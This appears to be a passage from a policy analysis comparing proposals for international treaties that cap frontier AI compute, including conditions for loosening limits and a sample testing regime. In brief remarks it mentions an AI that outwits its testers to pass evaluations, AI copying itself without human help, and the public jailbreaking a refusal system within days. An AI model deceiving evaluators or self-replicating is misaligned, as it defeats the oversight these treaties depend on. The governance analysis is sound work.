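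That remedy creates a new way to cheat. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a government could agree to stricter ones, secretly extend the old ones for its own chips and keep using those chips in a hidden data centre. Requiring several signatures would make this harder, as would chips that report which rules they are running.

Hardware could not enforce every limit, so the parties would still have to decide how many chips without the device anyone may connect. Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate this limit. The parties might lower it if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and raise it if oversight worked well or new safeguards made particular AI abilities less dangerous.

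They also consider rules that can only be loosened. After a serious incident, governments might ban all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe. Chip owners would not have to fear a later update crippling their hardware, but governments could not add restrictions if they discovered a new danger.

### Why a fixed compute limit loosens by itself

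Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. If that rate continued for five years, a developer who obeyed the 10^24 FLOP limit could build a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is 3^5, or 243, times the limit.

To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit to a third of its level every year. After about 4.2 years, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts in the draft. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

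This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better algorithms. They admit that they dislike the idea, and the ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. Their draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about better algorithms, because these also help the developers with the most compute. Those developers should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so governments may only need to control the most advanced models at any given time. This argument works for dangers such as cyberattacks, if defenders have time to repair their systems. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a stronger model may not be able to protect people from a weapon that a weaker one helped to make.

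### Conditions for lifting the limits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such agreements should end. It surveys eight treaties or treaty regimes covering nuclear, biological and naval weapons, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The drafters mainly planned for states that wanted to leave early. The missile defence treaty, for example, had no end date but let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events", as the United States did in 2002.

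Negotiators do have some experience with loosening. The southern bluefin tuna commission raises its catch limit when the stock recovers, but the agreement itself continues. An AI agreement could likewise raise its compute limit in steps, as Finke envisions. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that a few weaker countries outside the agreement could still try to develop frontier AI.

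He grades seven types of condition on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has passed, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether the parties can tell beyond doubt that the condition is met. Sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for loosening or ending | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
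|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **A fixed end date** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A joint global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Progress in safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Conditions written later** | – | – | High | Medium |

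No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. For example, anyone can check whether five years have passed, but the passage of time is not evidence that AI has become safer. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

The grades are Finke's own judgement, and some are debatable. The medium grade for the accuracy of an absence of incidents looks generous, because a year without incidents under strict limits may only show that the limits are working. He doubts that such a year would prove much about safety without them.

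Progress in preparedness scores best on accuracy, but somebody has to define it. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether lifting the limits would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe over a set period, for example 25 years. Governments might reject the answer if they weighed mass unemployment and human extinction differently from the experts. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, but researchers might solve every problem on the list and leave another danger unaddressed. Finke does not recommend a particular test.

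### A five-year agreement

Finke recommends writing the conditions for loosening the limits while the limits are in force, since nobody can yet write good ones. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose the conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw over extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

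The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but Finke would put the limits before the research because AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait. This is sensible, since a review after five years could use evidence of how the limits had affected both AI and safety research.

Letting the agreement expire by default is more doubtful. Extending it takes the parties' consent, so a government that wants the limits to end can refuse and wait, as a navy that wanted bigger battleships could under the 1936 treaty. Finke recognises that developers who expect a fixed term to end would prepare for it. They could stockpile chips and start very large training runs the day after the agreement expired.

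Five years is also a long time for a fixed limit. At the 2026 pace, AI capabilities would double 15 times in that period, though the agreement should slow this. Finke knows that a compute limit does not stop progress, but his recommendation has no rule for lowering the limit during the five years. The parties would therefore decide whether to continue when the limit was least effective. Scher and colleagues think five years might also be too short to make advanced AI safe, and their draft has no end date.

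The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke bases his four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a party could give notice and be free to respond by the time it was finished. But the other parties would also have only four months to prepare for a rival's departure. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and a departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This would protect the remaining parties much more, but the United States and China may not want to agree to those terms.

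### The case for loosening

Most of these agreements aim to slow progress. A false alarm does more harm when progress is slow, because a developer wrongly placed above a threshold could carry the extra duties for years. The parties therefore need a way to correct mistakes, especially if the limits work well.

Agreeing on a way to end the limits may also persuade governments to join. A government that expects large economic gains from AI will hesitate to give them up indefinitely. Finke notes that some people see the lack of consensus on how to end the limits as a barrier to an agreement.

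Loosening may help to keep countries in the agreement as well. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that can each keep the agreement or secretly break it to win an AI race. Keeping it is worth 1 to each power. Winning is worth W, a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first to cheat wins with probability q. Losing is worth nothing. Neither power gains from cheating as long as:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

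Aarne and Petrie suggest values of W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, which make the agreement stable if the first cheat's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If safety research cut p, the risk of catastrophe, from 10 to 2 per cent, that threshold would fall to 68 per cent, because racing would be less dangerous. Making AI safer could therefore weaken the agreement, unless the parties share some of the gains by relaxing the limits.

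The model is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W were 2, the limit would drop from 74 to 56 per cent. Still, it is reasonable to expect governments to lose patience with restrictions once they think the danger has passed.

### The case against loosening

A condition for loosening limits gives developers a test to beat. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system designed to refuse harmful requests. No tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If an agreement had tied loosening to the first test, governments would have loosened its limits because of safeguards that the public could soon break.

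People who want the limits to stay could manipulate the conditions too. If loosening depended on a year without incidents, they could cause an incident. If it depended on a joint global project that had to include a certain country, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

The most serious objection is that some mistakes are permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. At most, governments can prevent large amounts of further training. If the parties raise a limit in spring and a company publishes a dangerous model in summer, restoring the limit in autumn will not undo the release. Published research is just as hard to withdraw.

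Tests also provide better evidence of ability than of safety. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. His argument helps with false alarms, provided that testers have given the model enough time and computing power to show what it can do. It doesn't help to decide when a model that has the ability is under good enough control.

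These objections apply much more to limits on publishing model weights than to monitoring or approval requirements. Governments can restore monitoring or an approval requirement within weeks if they drop it by mistake, so a loosening rule carries little risk there, but they cannot recall weights that have been published.

### Capabilities that should never be permitted

Some people would not loosen the limits at all. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, who argues that humanity should never develop AI above certain levels of capability. A treaty cannot guarantee this, because the 1969 convention on the law of treaties allows the parties to end any treaty if they all consent. Scher and colleagues' draft is close to a permanent ban, because the ban continues until at least the United States and China agree to change it.

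The main disagreement is over whether any safeguard could be good enough to justify loosening the rules. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, better security and filters reduce it, and evidence about them should count. But an AI that can outwit everyone trying to control it may also pass a test by outwitting the testers. If that is the danger, the parties should not treat a good test result as a reason to loosen anything.

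An agreement could have different loosening rules for compute limits and for direct restrictions on dangerous abilities. Finke suggests that governments might eventually adopt such restrictions, for example on an AI's ability to copy itself without human help. These might never need loosening, because they would not affect harmless models, however much compute was used to train them. A compute limit will eventually need correcting because it is only a rough proxy for danger. But nobody has yet written definitions of dangerous abilities that developers could not get around.

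### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It uses a time horizon as the indicator, but a real agreement would also need tests for hacking, biology and other dangers. The numbers are placeholders. Before adopting any numbers, the parties could test them against simulated AI progress, as the tuna commission did with simulated fish stocks.

| Part | Rule |
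|---|---|
| **Models covered** | All models above 10^25 FLOP; this figure falls to a third each year unless the parties agree on another rate |
| **Regular tests** | Before release and every three months |
| **Reading above 12 hours** | Monthly tests; the weights stay private until at least the second test |
| **Reading above 24 hours** | Provisional duties within two weeks: better protection against theft, monitoring of use and no publication of weights |
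| **Confirmation** | A second laboratory tests the model with its own tasks within 60 days; if the developer refuses access, the crossing counts as confirmed |
| **Full duties** | The provisional duties, plus outside approval for each release and each further training run |
| **Loosening after an error** | Full duties end when both laboratories put the model below 16 hours |
| **Loosening after progress in safety** | Duties other than the ban on publishing weights can end one at a time, after safeguards survive six months of public attack; each exemption lasts a year |
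| **Yearly revision** | The parties can change the indicators, thresholds and duties |
| **Dangers without an indicator** | An expert panel can impose provisional duties for 90 days, and a majority of the parties can renew them |
| **If the parties disagree** | Existing rules continue, but any halt to training ends after 90 days |

Whether a duty continues when the parties disagree depends on how much harm it would do by lasting too long. Better security would do limited harm, so that duty continues. A halt is expensive, and a government would be reluctant to accept one that a rival could prolong by refusing to vote, so a halt ends unless the parties agree to extend it.

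The automatic reduction in the compute figure makes up for better algorithms without a yearly vote, but it would also cover many more models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the compute figure would fall below that level after just over two years. Testers would need a quick first check to avoid spending most of their time on harmless models.

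Confirmation requires a second laboratory to examine a company's most valuable secret. Scher and colleagues' draft offers a workable solution by having the technical body test models in its own or other monitored facilities and give governments only a summary. The design also needs longer tests than METR or AISI had in mid-2026.

The second reading has three possible results. Above 24 hours, the full duties begin. Between 16 and 24, the provisional duties continue and the second laboratory tests again the next quarter. Below 16, the provisional duties end. This gap between the two thresholds is the hysteresis. With the measurement error assumed earlier for a single test, and independent errors at the two laboratories, the chances are:

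| True time horizon | Full duties begin | Provisional duties continue | Duties end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 hours (false alarm)** | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **32 hours (true crossing)** | 73% | 20% | 7% |

Ending the duties at any second reading below 24 hours would immediately clear 80 per cent of the false alarms instead of half, but it would also let 27 per cent of these true crossings escape at this stage instead of 7 per cent.

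Suppose a company finishes a model with a true time horizon of 32 hours, which is above the 24-hour trigger. The test before release has a 73 per cent chance of a reading above 24 hours. Most of the lower readings would still be above 12 hours, so the weights would stay private and the model would be tested again a month later. With the second test, the overall chance of detecting the crossing is about 91 per cent.

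The provisional duties start two weeks after the high reading, while the second laboratory is still checking it, so confirmation doesn't delay the response. If a model crosses the threshold through further training between quarterly tests, the average lag is about two months, during which capabilities grow 1.4-fold at the current pace. The maximum lag is three and a half months if the first test afterwards detects the crossing. A yearly review followed by negotiations would take about 18 months on average.

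Now suppose the model's true time horizon is 16 hours, so a result above 24 hours is a false alarm. A single test gives that result one time in five. In half of those cases, the second laboratory clears the model within 60 days, and the company has lost a few weeks and some money. In a fifth of them, the second laboratory makes the same mistake and the full duties begin. To lift those duties, the company needs both laboratories to put the model below 16 hours, which has a one-in-four chance at each quarterly test. The company would wait a year on average, so it should be able to request extra tests with new tasks.

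The monthly tests can produce false alarms. A 16-hour model will often test above 12 hours, and three monthly tests then have a 48 per cent chance of at least one reading above 24. Averaging the three readings would reduce that chance to about 7 per cent but would delay the response to a true crossing by up to two months. Since the provisional duties are fairly light, the parties should probably accept the false alarms at that stage and use averages when deciding on the full duties.

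The indicators may miss a danger. Suppose a model with a time horizon of only ten hours turns out to be extremely good at talking employees into revealing passwords. It passes every test because nobody thought to measure persuasion. The yearly revision could add a new indicator, but the parties would wait an average of six months for it. The expert panel can act as soon as it hears of the first incidents. Its 90 days are three times as long as the emergency period in Scher and colleagues' draft, and that shorter period would leave little time to develop a test of persuasion.

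A government might use this power against a rival's successful product, so the panel can impose only the provisional duties. Companies might also hide incidents to avoid these duties. Even if they report honestly, the panel, the tests and the yearly revision can help only when a danger gives some warning before it causes a catastrophe. A general limit on training, such as Scher and colleagues' ban, offers some protection against unforeseen dangers, but it also blocks many harmless models.
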